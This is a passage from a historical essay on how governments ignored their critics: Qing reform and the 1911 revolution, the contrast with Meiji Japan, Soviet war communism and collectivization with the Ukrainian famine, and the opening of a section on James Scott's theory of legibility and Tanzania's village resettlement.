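Guo's warning was missed in the strict sense, because he gave it well before the defeat, he was the dynasty's representative, and the people who suppressed his diary had read it. His advice about the students was specific enough for Li to act on. His larger argument, that China should reform its political institutions, was less specific and left unclear what a minister should do first.

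Elman reports that Ho Qi and Hu Liyuan, writing from Hong Kong in the 1880s, criticized Li Hongzhang for concentrating on the navy when basic reform of internal administration was more urgent. British rule in Hong Kong protected them from the Qing authorities but left them outside the government they wanted to persuade.

Yan Fu was just the kind of expert the movement meant to produce. He trained at the Fuzhou shipyard's school and at the naval college in Greenwich, where he got to know Guo, and then taught at Li's naval academy in Tianjin. But the best government careers still depended on the civil service examinations, which tested classical learning, so Yan took the provincial examination four times, failing each time.

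In 1895, as China was losing the war, Yan published newspaper essays that traced Western power to political liberty and the free search for truth. He later ridiculed the official hope of adding Western functions to a Chinese body, saying an ox's body could not do a horse's work. Nobody punished him, and his translations of Western thinkers made him famous. But his public criticism came too late to be a warning about the Self-Strengthening program.

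The court also heard from people who thought the movement had gone too far. Some senior officials opposed learning from the West in civilian industry throughout the period, and opponents of railways blocked most railway construction. Listening to critics would therefore not have been enough, because the court had no way short of a war to find out which of them were right.

### A hundred days, then ten years

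The defeat ended the argument about whether China needed more than weapons. On June 11, 1898, the young Guangxu Emperor began issuing reform edicts, many of them inspired by the scholar Kang Youwei. Over the next hundred days or so, he ordered new schools, a new style of examination essay, support for industry and the closing of redundant government offices, and he gave ordinary subjects the right to petition the throne. In September he gave Yan Fu an audience.

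A week later his aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, took back control and confined him to the palace grounds. The government executed six reformers without trial, and Kang escaped abroad. Cixi canceled most of the edicts but kept the new university in Beijing.

The Hundred Days ended before a lack of money could make any of its reforms fail. The emperor threatened the posts and income of many officials before he had the power to protect his policies, so the episode is evidence only about reforming without officials' consent. It also made later reform harder by driving some of the dynasty's most energetic supporters into exile.

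In 1900 Cixi backed the Boxers, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians, and eight foreign powers occupied Beijing. The settlement required China to pay 450 million taels over 39 years. In January 1901, while still in flight from the capital, she announced reforms that came to include much of what she had canceled in 1898.

These New Policies lasted until the dynasty fell. The government set up a department of commerce in 1903, built modern schools and trained a Western-style New Army. It ended the civil service examinations in 1905, published the principles of a future constitution in 1908 and allowed elected provincial assemblies to meet in 1909. There were reasonable arguments for each reform, but the government had to pay for all of them while it was paying the indemnity. It did so mostly through new local taxes, and peasants who saw little benefit from the schools sometimes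 burned them down.

Abolishing the examinations was the riskiest step. For about 1,300 years they had given educated families a reason to support whichever dynasty was in power, since a son who passed could become an official. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, tested whether removing that prospect helped bring about the revolution. The government had set a quota for how many candidates in each prefecture could pass the entry-level examination, and some prefectures had far larger quotas relative to their population than others. Those prefectures therefore had more people who stood to lose when the examinations ended in 1905.

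Across 262 prefectures, those with higher quotas per person were more likely to produce revolutionaries after the examinations ended, and had more uprisings in 1911. Because these prefectures might have been richer or better educated, Bai and Jia also used variation in quotas that came from features such as the number of small rivers, which had influenced how earlier governments drew administrative boundaries. They still found the link. They also found that students who had gone to Japan contributed to the revolution, so lost careers were not the only cause.

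### The railway revolt

In May 1911 the government announced that it would nationalize the main railway lines and borrow from foreign banks to build them. Sheng Xuanhuai, by then the minister responsible for railways, promoted the policy. He had a case, since the provincial companies had collected a lot of money and laid very little track.

In Sichuan, however, much of that money had come from a levy on land rents, so many families owned shares whether they wanted them or not. The government's compensation terms were poor, and the foreign loans seemed to put the railway under foreign control. Zheng's *The Politics of Rights and the 1911 Revolution in China* describes how fast the opposition grew. In Chengdu, the provincial capital, a Railway Protection Association formed branches for students, women, silk workers, children and even beggars in less than a month. A sedan-chair carrier who gave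 money declared that "coolies are citizens too". The association's daily newsletter reached a circulation of nearly 15,000.

Most of the leaders belonged to the gentry, the class of examination degree holders who had helped to run the country for centuries. Many had studied in Japan and held official posts, and they had gained political standing in the new provincial assembly. When the governor-general arrested them in September, the protest turned into an armed revolt, and the court sent troops from neighboring Hubei to put it down.

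On October 10, New Army officers in Hubei mutinied at Wuchang, across the river from Hanyang. Within days the rebels also held the arsenal Zhang Zhidong had built next to his ironworks. Fourteen provinces had declared independence by the end of November. New Army officers began the revolt in the first six. The gentry and officials in five others, including Sichuan, broke from the dynasty with little or no help from the revolutionaries.

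The government had created the New Army to defend the dynasty and the assemblies to attract support for it. In 1911 the army's officers used their weapons against the dynasty, and several assembly leaders helped form the governments that replaced it. The reforms had made these organizations strong enough to act without giving their members enough reason to stay loyal.

Zheng would object that this explanation is too mechanical, because she thinks the decisive change was in ideas. The gentry and their followers had come to believe in rights, equality and popular sovereignty, so they no longer accepted an emperor's authority to decide what happened to their railway. Half a century earlier, during the Taiping war, many officials and gentry had chosen to die rather than abandon the dynasty. Bai and Jia's results can't settle this, because people who had lost a career would also have been more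 open to new ideas. But without those ideas, it is hard to explain why beggars and sedan-chair carriers joined a dispute about shares.

### Why Japan managed it

Japan's leaders also made expensive mistakes. In the 1870s the Meiji government, which had replaced the shoguns' military rule in 1868, decided to build a large ironworks at Kamaishi. Local experts advised starting small and learning by doing. The government overruled them, hired German engineers and imported two 25-ton furnaces, and the plant closed within 196 days of starting up. A merchant, Tanaka Chōbei, took it over and went back to furnaces of 5 or 6 tons. His workers needed 22 months and 49 trials to get these smaller furnaces working.

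This resembles what happened at Hanyang, including the sale to a businessman. The main differences are that the Japanese government gave up sooner and the new owner changed the method at once. Japan's advantage may have come more from ending bad projects early than from avoiding them.

Historians and political scientists disagree about where this advantage came from. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, trace it to the two countries' past positions, since China had been the leading power in East Asia and Japan had been a lesser power. A state that has been dominant for centuries has practices that seem to have worked, officials who are proud of them and interest groups that benefit from them. Haym and Motin call this "embeddedness". A state that has long been weak has fewer such practices to give up. Reform also requires leaders who see the need for it and an elite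 that unites behind them, and long dominance makes both less likely.

The theory fits 1861–95 well, when the court stayed neutral and officials were divided. It also fits 1898, when the emperor was convinced and most of the court was not. It fits 1911 less well. By then the provincial elites were deserting the dynasty because they wanted constitutional government sooner than the court would grant it, not because they were attached to the old ways. The theory also risks being circular, because Haym and Motin recognize embeddedness partly by leaders' and elites' resistance to new practices, and embeddedness is meant to explain that resistance.

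The economists Sng and Moriguchi offer a competing explanation based on state capacity. They argue that China was too large to govern well with premodern transport. An emperor could not easily check on distant tax collectors, who kept part of what they took. If he demanded more, the peasants might revolt. So taxes per person fell even as the economy grew, and the state had less to spend on public works. Japan was compact enough for its rulers to collect more per person and provide more roads, ports and emergency granaries. The Meiji government inherited these advantages.

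In the economic history blog post *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, Pseudoerasmus summarizes this argument and then disputes it. The Qing state put down the Taiping and several other great rebellions at about the same time, which a weak government could hardly have done. Its revenue rose after 1850, mainly from customs duties. At the end of the dynasty, its total real revenue matched the peak of the early eighteenth century, although revenue per person did not. The shoguns' supposedly more capable government fell within about ten years of Japan's opening to the West.

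Pseudoerasmus argues that the important difference was that part of Japan's elite was ready for radical change much earlier than China's. Japan had been divided into nearly independent domains with their own armies and laws. Several in the southwest, which had been on the losing side of a civil war in 1600, were strong enough to overthrow the shoguns in 1868 and put new people in charge. China was unified, so its reformers had no comparable base. Ma similarly argues that the Qing court had a monopoly on both power and ideology, so new ideas had to come from outside the empire.

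This disagreement is partly about what "capacity" means. Haym and Motin think the Chinese state reached much further into society than Japan's did, which is nearly the opposite of Sng and Moriguchi's view. The Qing had an old, centralized bureaucracy but collected little tax per person, and a government like that may be good at keeping order but bad at building railways.

Comparing only two countries can't separate these causes, because China was at once larger, more centralized and used to dominance. The contrast is less stark at the regional level, since the lower Yangzi region around Shanghai grew at rates comparable to Japan's between the world wars. This does little to support the case for the dynasty, because most of that growth came after it had fallen and in an area where foreign firms and institutions were important.

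### Too slow or too fast

Before 1895 the dynasty reformed too slowly. It obstructed railways and private factories, and it kept the civil service examinations even though it complained of having no engineers. Its own diplomats and managers had already described foreign examples it could have followed.

It is less clear that the changes after 1901 were too fast. Within about five years in the 1870s, Japan's new government abolished the domains, introduced conscription and compulsory schooling, imposed a new land tax and ended the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the warrior class. The samurai lost at least as much as China's examination candidates did, and thousands of them rebelled in 1877, but the government defeated them.

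Japan established a steady central revenue and a loyal army early. The land tax of 1873 gave the central government a regular income in cash, and the samurai received government bonds in exchange for their stipends. The conscripts who defeated the samurai rebels answered to the central government. The Qing had built neither a central treasury nor a loyal army during its decades of slow change, though rapid reform would require both. When it attempted changes as large as Japan's, it was still paying off the Boxer indemnity and the foreign loans it had taken out to pay Japan, and it depended on provincial troops whose officers were often closer to local elites than to Beijing.

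The dynasty therefore reformed too slowly at first, and then faster than its institutions could handle. It was also hard to reform quickly and still win people's consent. According to Yan Fu's son, Yan met the revolutionary Sun Yat-sen in London in 1905 and told him that education had to come first. Sun replied that no one lived long enough to wait for that.

An earlier start might not have saved the Qing. The Manchus were a small minority ruling a Chinese majority, and any reform that shared power threatened their position. In May 1911 the court finally appointed the cabinet that constitutionalists had demanded, but filled most of it with Manchus, several from the imperial family. Many moderate reformers then gave up on the dynasty. If the court had set up assemblies and a national army in the 1870s, China might have gained thirty years of practice with them, but the emperor might also have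 lost his throne much sooner.

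## Soviet Russia: certainty in a theory of society

Unlike the Qing court, the Bolsheviks had a settled theory of how societies change, and it covered nearly everything. These revolutionary socialists, who seized power in Russia in November 1917, took from Karl Marx the idea that history is a struggle between classes. They expected industrial workers to end private ownership and run the economy for the general good. This was hard to apply in Russia, where about four-fifths of the people lived by small-scale farming. Vladimir Lenin, the party's leader, fitted the peasants into this theory by dividing them into classes too. He expected the poor peasants to side with the workers, the middle ones to waver, and the richest, the kulaks, to resist.

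Overconfidence in a theory like this differs from recklessness, in which a leader knows that a plan may fail and gambles on it anyway, and from ignorance, in which a leader has never seen the evidence against it. The Bolsheviks sometimes gambled. The German Marxist Karl Kautsky (1918) complained in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* that they had staked everything on revolutions breaking out across Europe. But their grain policy is a case of overconfidence, because they had early and detailed evidence that it was going wrong and used their theory to explain the evidence away.

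Rosa Luxemburg, a revolutionary who otherwise had little patience with Kautsky, described this habit of mind in *The Russian Revolution*, which she wrote in a German prison in 1918 (Luxemburg, 1922). She accused Lenin and his colleague Leon Trotsky of assuming that the party had a "ready-made formula" for socialism and only had to apply it energetically. She thought a government could abolish old institutions by decree but would have to learn how to build new ones through trial and error.

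### Taking the surplus

In 1917 the Bolsheviks let the peasants divide up the landlords' estates. But the First World War had left the factories with little to sell, so peasants had little reason to send grain to the cities, and by the spring of 1918 the cities were hungry. The government responded with the policies historians call war communism. In 1918 it enforced a state monopoly on grain, banned private trade in food and sent armed workers into the villages to seize whatever rich peasants held beyond their own needs. From 1919 it required each province to hand over a quota of grain at a fixed price, which inflation soon made meaningless. It also nationalized industry, including even small workshops by the end of 1920.

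In August 1918, Kautsky identified the problem with the seizures. If the state took everything above a farmer's needs, he wrote, the farmer would produce "only the indispensable minimum". A family that needed one ton of grain a year and could grow three would keep one ton either way, so it would gain nothing by growing the other two. Kautsky accepted that a government might manage this briefly in an emergency, but he expected it to ruin farming as a regular practice.

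Lenin replied within months in *The Proletarian Revolution and the Renegade Kautsky*. He quoted Kautsky's fear that the seizures would bring civil war into farming just when farming needed peace, and mocked it as tenderness toward "grain profiteers". He added that the government had already extended the seizures to the whole country, and he counted civil war in the villages among the party's achievements. Yet he knew about the underlying problem, remarking in the same reply that peasants wanted goods for their grain, not money, and that there were too few goods to give them.

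To prove that the villages supported him, he also pointed out that Bolsheviks held 950 of the 967 voting seats at the latest national congress of soviets, the elected councils in whose name the party ruled. But the government had expelled the main rival socialist parties from the soviets that summer, so he could not judge what peasants thought from that figure.

If an official's theory predicts as much resistance to good policies as to bad ones, resistance gives him no reason to doubt his own policy. Suppose he is 90 percent sure that a policy is sound. He expects to find hidden grain in 20 percent of districts if the policy is sound and in 80 percent if it isn't. Finding hidden grain in one district should cut his confidence to 69 percent, and finding it in a second should cut it to 36 percent. But if he believes that kulaks will hide grain in 80 percent of districts under any socialist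 policy, sound or not, he can find it in a hundred districts and still be 90 percent sure.

By 1921 peasants were sowing about 35 percent less land than in 1916, according to figures in Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*. Large factories were producing about a fifth of their prewar output.

War communism's defenders attribute the policy to the civil war that began in 1918, and they are partly right. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* describes the measures as "siege expedients" that in important respects went against what the Bolsheviks had expected to do. Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theoretical economist, did not set out to justify them in theory until 1919–20, so the Bolsheviks had not planned the whole system from theory in advance. But that doesn't excuse them for continuing to extend the system in its last year, when they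 had largely won the war. By then they had come to regard an emergency measure as a stage on the way to communism.

### How Lenin reversed course

In March 1921 the sailors at Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, revolted. They had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917, but now they demanded free elections to the soviets and an end to the detachments that confiscated food. The Red Army crushed the revolt. During the fighting, the party's Tenth Congress, which Lenin's *Address to the Communist Party* (1921) had opened, agreed to stop requisitioning food.

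The replacement was the New Economic Policy, or NEP. The state taxed a set part of the harvest and let peasants sell the rest. A family that could grow three tons now had a reason to do so, because after a tax of, say, half a ton, it would keep two and a half. The government also allowed private shops and small private factories, but kept control of the banks, foreign trade and large industry.

In an article for the revolution's fourth anniversary, Lenin (1921) wrote that the party had expected to organize production and distribution on communist lines by state order in a country of small peasants. Experience, he wrote, had proved this expectation wrong. Three days later, in *The New Economic Policy And The Tasks Of The Political Education Departments* (1921), he told officials that requisitioning had been the main cause of that spring's crisis.

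Several things made the reversal possible. The Kronstadt rebellion, large peasant revolts and strikes in Petrograd threatened the government itself. Party members still argued in public, as they had that winter over the role of trade unions. Lenin had enough authority to call for a retreat without losing his position. Because war communism had begun as a wartime measure, the party could drop it at the end of the war without giving up socialism.

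The correction came too late for that year's harvest. Drought struck the Volga region, where requisitioning had left peasants with few reserves, and about five million people died in the famine of 1921–22. The government did at least admit the famine and accept foreign help, most of it American.

Two features of the reversal mattered later. The congress that ended requisitioning also virtually banned organized factions within the party, which would make it harder for future critics to gather support. Lenin also kept most of the theory behind the policy he had abandoned. In August 1921, with the famine under way, he wrote that the enemy was now "everyday economics in a small-peasant country" and described small property as an element that surrounded the party like the air. He wanted to win peasants over gradually, but a less patient leader could share his view of small property and reject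 his gradual approach.

### The second grain crisis

Farming recovered under the NEP, but in the winter of 1927–28 the state bought far less grain than it had planned, and the leadership disagreed about why. Alexei Rykov, the head of the government, pointed to a shortage of goods for peasants to buy. In *Five Years Plan of National Economy*, Rykov (1928) explained that the government had been building up a reserve of goods to exchange for the harvest, but a war scare had raised demand and used up the reserve before the buying season began. The state's low grain prices gave peasants another reason to delay selling. Joseph Stalin, by then the most powerful man in the party, blamed kulaks for hoarding. In January 1928 he traveled to Siberia and told officials to confiscate the grain.

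Confiscation produced grain that winter, which seemed to confirm his diagnosis. It would have done so under either explanation.

Economists were having a related argument about planning. An introduction to Rykov's *Questions of Soviet Economy* (1928) distinguishes a "genetic" school, which wanted to base plans on existing trends in a mainly peasant economy, from a "teleological" school, which wanted to transform the economy through rapid industrialization. Nikolai Kondratiev, who ran a research institute on business conditions in Moscow, belonged to the genetic school. He argued that setting precise five-year targets required more foresight than any economist had, and that industry could not safely grow faster than agriculture. Stalin had also been on this side at first.

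Alexander Chayanov, an agricultural economist, challenged the class theory. He argued that a peasant family, unlike a small capitalist firm, pays no wages and works until the extra food or income is no longer worth the extra drudgery. A couple with four small children will work harder than a couple with none, and will farm more land when the children are old enough to help. In his view, many "rich" peasants were simply at a productive stage of family life. If he was right, a campaign against kulaks would often remove the households with the most working hands. Chayanov favored cooperatives for selling, processing and credit, while families kept working their own fields.

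Bukharin made the most prominent attack on Stalin's new course in a *Pravda* article of September 30, 1928, known in English as "Notes of an Economist" and nominally aimed at Trotsky's defeated followers. In the article, which an early translation titled *Observations of an Economist* (Bukharin 1928), he examined a draft of the Five-Year Plan in which industrial investment jumped by almost 40 percent in 1929–30 and then grew by 7, 1 and 8 percent in the following years. He asked how anyone could carry out the plan with about 20 percent less building material than it needed, since nobody could build a real factory with "future bricks". He predicted that builders would have to abandon half-finished projects, that the strain would spread to other industries, and that trying to speed up growth would end up slowing it.

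His argument about the peasants was close to Kautsky's from ten years earlier. In a fuller translation in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, he wrote that any branch of production stagnates or shrinks if it regularly fails to recover its costs plus something for expansion. If the state took too much from grain growers, they would turn to other crops or go back to feeding only themselves. Industry depended on farms for cotton, hides, wool and exports, so taking too much from farms would eventually hurt the factories.

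Bukharin accepted that agriculture should pay for some of the new industry, and he supported collective farms that grew gradually alongside private ones. He was not a neutral witness, since he had supplied the theory for war communism, but he had changed his mind after watching it fail. He warned that the economy was "much too centralised" and that officials would draw up any plan the leaders wanted and laugh about it among themselves afterward.

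In his reply, a speech also printed in *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, Stalin conceded part of the point. He said that fast industrialization required the largest possible investment, and that this put all the government's plans in "a state of tension". Stalin knew he was taking a risk with the pace of industry, but he was certain about the peasants.

### Collectivization and famine

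Forced collectivization began in late 1929. Officials and brigades of city workers pressed whole villages to join collective farms. The police deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks in 1930 and 1931, and officials could easily report a peasant as a kulak for refusing to join. Many families killed their animals rather than give them up, and the country lost roughly half its cattle and horses between 1928 and 1933.

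In March 1930, with peasants rioting in many regions, Stalin published an article accusing local officials of being "dizzy with success". More than half of the collectivized households left the farms within months. This looked a little like the retreat of 1921, but Stalin blamed the officials rather than the policy, and the campaign resumed in the autumn. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 percent of rural households in the Soviet Union belonged to collective farms, and almost 70 percent of those in Ukraine.

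Collective farms made it easier for the state to take grain, because officials could collect from one barn instead of a hundred. The harvest of 1931 was poor, and news of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not lower its demands. Hungry peasants ate the grain they had saved for seed, which reduced the next harvest. Markevich and colleagues estimate the figures for Ukraine, in millions of tons, as follows (the percentages follow from their totals):

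| | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain harvest | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Taken by the state | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Share taken | 33% | 43% | 46% |

The government cut its grain targets in 1932 and took over 40 percent less from Ukraine than the year before. But the harvest had fallen even more, so the government took a larger share of it. Stalin sent two of his closest deputies, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, to enforce deliveries in Ukraine and the North Caucasus. When villages missed their quotas, officials punished them by seizing other food and stopping shipments of goods. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of both regions to peasants trying to leave. Relief to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams of food per person per day.

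Estimates of the death toll across the Soviet Union range from 5 to 10.8 million, including 1 to 1.5 million people in Kazakhstan, mostly ethnic Kazakhs.

In May 1933, near the peak of the famine, Stalin answered letters from the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov about conditions in the Don region. He wrote that the peasants had "sabotaged" his policy and were waging a "silent war" against the state. In 1918 Lenin had blamed hidden grain on rich peasants. Stalin now applied the same explanation to starving people, and no observation Sholokhov could have sent would have counted against it.

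### Why so many Ukrainians died

Historians have argued for decades about why people in Ukraine died at four to six times the rate of people in Russia. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum consider the famine a deliberate attack on Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft see no bias against Ukrainians as such, and argue that Ukraine suffered most because it was a major grain region that had bad weather in 1932.

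Markevich and colleagues tested these views with Soviet records that became available after 1991. They first checked whether Ukraine had enough food. After the state took its share of the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day, roughly a third less than the 0.778 kilograms that Soviet guidelines implied they needed. If the state had taken nothing from the countryside, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. If Ukraine had also fed its own cities but sent no grain elsewhere, each person would have had 0.79 kilograms, just above the guideline. Storage losses would push that below the guideline, but the guideline allows for heavy labor, and people can survive on less. The other republics could have fed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

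The main test compares 19 provinces in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus over time. In simplified form, the equation is:

deaths per 1,000 next year = β × (Ukrainian share × famine) + γ × (grain per person × famine) + other factors

The Ukrainian share comes from the 1926 census, and "famine" equals 1 for the harvest year 1932 and 0 otherwise. The other factors include how urban a province was, its usual death rate, and whatever affected all provinces in a given year. If poor harvests caused the deaths, γ should be negative, because provinces with more grain should have lost fewer people. If policy was harder on Ukrainians, β should be positive.

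β was positive and large. Between two provinces with the same predicted harvest, one populated entirely by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians, when the normal death rate was 21 per 1,000. γ was not negative, so provinces that grew more grain were no safer. The pattern also held within Russia and Belarus, where a quarter of the Ukrainians in the sample lived. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine deaths would have been 92 percent lower in Ukraine and 77 percent lower across the three republics.

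They also found a likely mechanism. The state took more grain from provinces where more Ukrainians lived than from others with similar harvests, and this accounts for about half of the difference in deaths. The procurement targets published in 1928 already had the same bias.

The sample of nineteen provinces is small, and the study infers who died from where they died because no one recorded famine deaths by ethnicity. It finds the same relationship among the much smaller districts inside provinces, which makes a coincidence less likely. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* adds an earlier result that also points to collectivization. Naumenko found that weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest, and that districts with more collective farms had more deaths than similar districts with fewer.

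Bad weather alone can't easily explain these findings, but they don't settle whether Stalin wanted Ukrainians to die. A government that expected the most resistance from Ukrainians, and set out to break it, could have produced the same numbers without intending a famine. Stalin had written in August 1932 that the government "could lose Ukraine", and in a decree that December the government accused Ukrainian nationalists of sabotaging grain collection. Whether or not they intended a famine, the leaders knew that people were starving and kept taking their grain.

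Overconfidence therefore explains less of this famine than of war communism's failure. It explains the decision to collectivize and the belief that peasants were hiding plenty of grain, but not why officials took more from Ukrainians than from Russians with the same harvest, or why they stopped hungry people from leaving.

### The critics' record

Six critics had warned about some part of this, from very different positions.

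| Critic | Warning | Result | What happened to the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kautsky, 1918 | Seizing surpluses will ruin farming; minority rule will bring civil war or apathy | Largely right, but he thought no dictatorship could stop the growth of capitalist farming | Fled the Nazis from Vienna; died in Amsterdam, 1938 |
| Luxemburg, 1918 | Without free elections and a free press, a dozen leaders will rule; peasants will fight for their new land | Right on both | Right-wing paramilitaries killed her in Berlin, January 1919 |
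| Boris Brutzkus, 1920–22 | Planners without market prices can't tell useful production from waste | Right about waste; the planned economy still grew and lasted until 1991 | Expelled in 1922; died in Jerusalem, 1938 |
| Chayanov, 1920s | Family farms suit much of agriculture better than merged ones | Largely right | Arrested in 1930, shot in 1937 |
| Kondratiev, 1920s | Industry can't safely outrun agriculture | Right about the danger, wrong if he thought it would stop industry | Arrested in 1930, shot in 1938 |
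| Bukharin, 1928 | Overstrained investment will stall; squeezed peasants will grow less | Right about farming; industry stumbled in 1933, then grew fast | Lost his posts in 1929, shot in 1938 |

Luxemburg's warning was not strictly a missed one, because it was published only in 1922, three years after her death. Workers' Liberty's *How British communists responded to Rosa Luxemburg's 1918 criticism* (2019) reprints an account saying that friends persuaded her not to publish it. Fiorillo (2017) points out that its publisher, Paul Levi, had just lost his place in the German Communist Party and used the manuscript against his opponents there. Savran, in *Rosa Luxemburg and the Russian Revolution*, argues that she changed her mind on the decisive issues during the German revolution of 1918–19. Even if she did, her forecast about rule by a dozen leaders was correct. Her remark that freedom is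 always freedom for "the one who thinks differently" was remembered long after the dispute, and in January 1988 East German dissidents displayed her words at the official parade in her honor.

The other warnings did reach people in power. Brutzkus's argument, which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had also made in 1920, appeared in a journal that Lenin read. Lenin recommended deporting nearly all of the journal's contributors. Bukharin was one of the most senior men in the country when he published his warning.

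The leaders also had some legitimate reasons to doubt their critics. The critics contradicted one another. Luxemburg thought the Bolsheviks should have kept the great estates whole under state ownership, while Kautsky thought Russia was unready for socialist farming of any kind. Luxemburg also dismissed Ukrainian nationalism as "tomfoolery", which was a poor guide to what came later. Many opponents had predicted that the regime would fall. In 1928 Bukharin ridiculed Brutzkus and other exiles for forecasting the "collapse of Soviet economy" when it was plainly growing. Each time such a prediction failed, the leaders had another reason to ignore the next warning, even if it was about something else.

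Kautsky's best point may have been one of his less dramatic ones, that socialist production needed detailed and reliable statistics and that a government which controlled the press would be tempted to publish only the figures that suited it. By the early 1930s the Soviet government was publicly exaggerating its harvests to show that collectivization worked. Markevich and colleagues had to reconstruct the real harvests from a secret report that planners had prepared for the highest officials.

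### Whether the industry was worth it

Stalin's defenders accept that his policies did terrible harm but say that the country gained something in return. The economy did grow. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, a set of slides by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), puts the rise in output per person between 1928 and 1940 at 80 percent, or about 5 percent a year. Electricity production grew ninefold, machine tool output grew twentyfold, and agriculture's share of the labor force fell from 74 to 54 percent.

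The war is a serious argument in defense of rapid industrialization. In 1931 Stalin said that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Germany invaded ten years later, and the new industry supplied the tanks and guns that helped to defeat it. A German victory would have killed many more Soviet citizens.

The economic historian Robert Allen made the most careful case for Soviet growth in *Farm to Factory* (2003). He argued that the Five-Year Plans' investment in heavy industry worked, and that the Soviet Union did better than most countries that had been equally poor. But his simulations suggested that Stalin's collectivization added little, and that similar investment would have achieved most of the result if peasants had kept farming and selling for themselves.

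Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, tested the claim with a model that divides the economy into farming and everything else. They measured "wedges", the gaps between how the economy used its workers and capital and how it would have used them in undistorted markets. They then projected the tsarist economy's wedges forward to estimate how Russia would have developed without Stalin's policies.

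In this comparison, Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, and better off by 16 percent after 1941. Someone born in 1928 ended up 1 percent worse off over a lifetime, while someone born in 1940 gained 16.5 percent, a result Blattman (2013) quotes in *Was Stalin necessary for Russian industrialization?*

The defenders therefore seem half right, but tsarist Russia is an easy standard to beat. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich report in *New Russian Economic History* that Russia underperformed the advanced economies throughout its history. Cheremukhin and colleagues also compared Stalin's record with Japan's and with a continued NEP. In a column reprinted in Anti-Dismal's *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (2014), they answered that question with "a definite 'no'", even on assumptions that favored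 him.

Their model also leaves out the people who died, because it measures the consumption of a typical survivor. Markevich and colleagues note that a later version of the research excludes the cost of the famine for lack of data. Including that cost could only make Stalin's record look worse.

No growth model can show whether a slower-growing Soviet Union would have lost the war. It might have had fewer tanks in 1941, but it would have had several million more people and many more horses. Its peasants, some of whom at first welcomed the German army, would have had less reason to hate the government. Even if the factories were necessary, a defender still has to explain why the famine was necessary, since by Markevich and colleagues' figures the Soviet Union grew enough grain in 1932 to feed both its workers and its peasants.

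## Simplifying a society in order to administer it: Scott's theory and Tanzania's villages

The American political scientist James C. Scott thought collective farms appealed to Soviet officials largely because it was easy to take grain from them. In *Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998), he argued that governments often rearrange a society so that they can administer it, and that the worst failures of social engineering began this way. His examples include Soviet collectivization, the Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of Tanzania's peasants into villages. Tanzania is a good test because its president ordered the forced resettlement five years after warning against it in print.

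### What an official can see

Scott's central term is legibility, meaning how easily officials can count, map and record a society from the center. Local people can usually manage without it. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), his essay for Cato Unbound, describes a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Either name tells a local where the road goes. But four other nearby towns have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs the state's name for it, Route 77.

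Governments want legibility mainly so they can collect taxes and conscript soldiers, and people who understand this may resist. In 1427 officials in Florence tried to record the name, age, wealth and land of everyone in the city's territory. About a third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside, where neighbors had no use for one. The Tuscans were slow to cooperate, and the census failed.

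A government may go further and change the thing it is measuring. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber the crown could sell each year. One forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, had assistants put a nail in every tree in a sample plot, using a different color for each of five tree sizes. He then calculated the number of trees of each size by subtracting the leftover nails from the number they started with. Foresters later made forests easier to count by planting Norway spruce of the same age in straight rows.

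The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success, but peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old mixed forest had given them. Growth declined only with the second crop, after the first had used up soil that the old forest had built up. The uniform trees were also more vulnerable to storms and disease.

The foresters had ignored what Scott calls *metis*, a Greek word he uses for knowledge that comes only from practice. One example is a farmer's knowledge of which corner of a field floods in a wet year. Scott thinks every formal plan relies on some of this knowledge. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers can nearly stop a factory by doing only what the rules require.

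### Four conditions for a disaster

Scott's argument can be set out in six premises. The first four explain how governments come to impose such schemes, and the last two explain why the schemes fail:

1. Administrative simplification gives a government the means to reorganize a society.
2. High modernism, a strong confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines, gives it the wish to do so.
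3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to use force.
4. War, revolution or colonial rule has left society too weak to resist.
5. Every design leaves out practical knowledge that people need to make it work.
6. A scheme fails to the extent that it ignores or suppresses this knowledge.

Scott claims that each of the first four conditions is necessary for "a full-fledged disaster", but he is less clear about whether together they are enough to cause one. He calls the first three together only "potentially lethal", yet he also writes that authoritarian schemes "inevitably fail" when they exclude local knowledge. Even this stronger claim doesn't imply that a catastrophe is certain, because a scheme can fail without killing anyone.

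The conditions also overlap. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes another passage in the book, where Scott lists three elements instead of four and treats simplification and high modernism as a single ambition. That ambition is close to what "social engineering" means, so a case without it would be strange. Scott's claims about the state's use of force and society's weakness are the ones worth testing. If he is right, planners who face elections and organized citizens may waste a lot of money, but they won't cause a disaster on the Soviet scale.

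### Villages by choice

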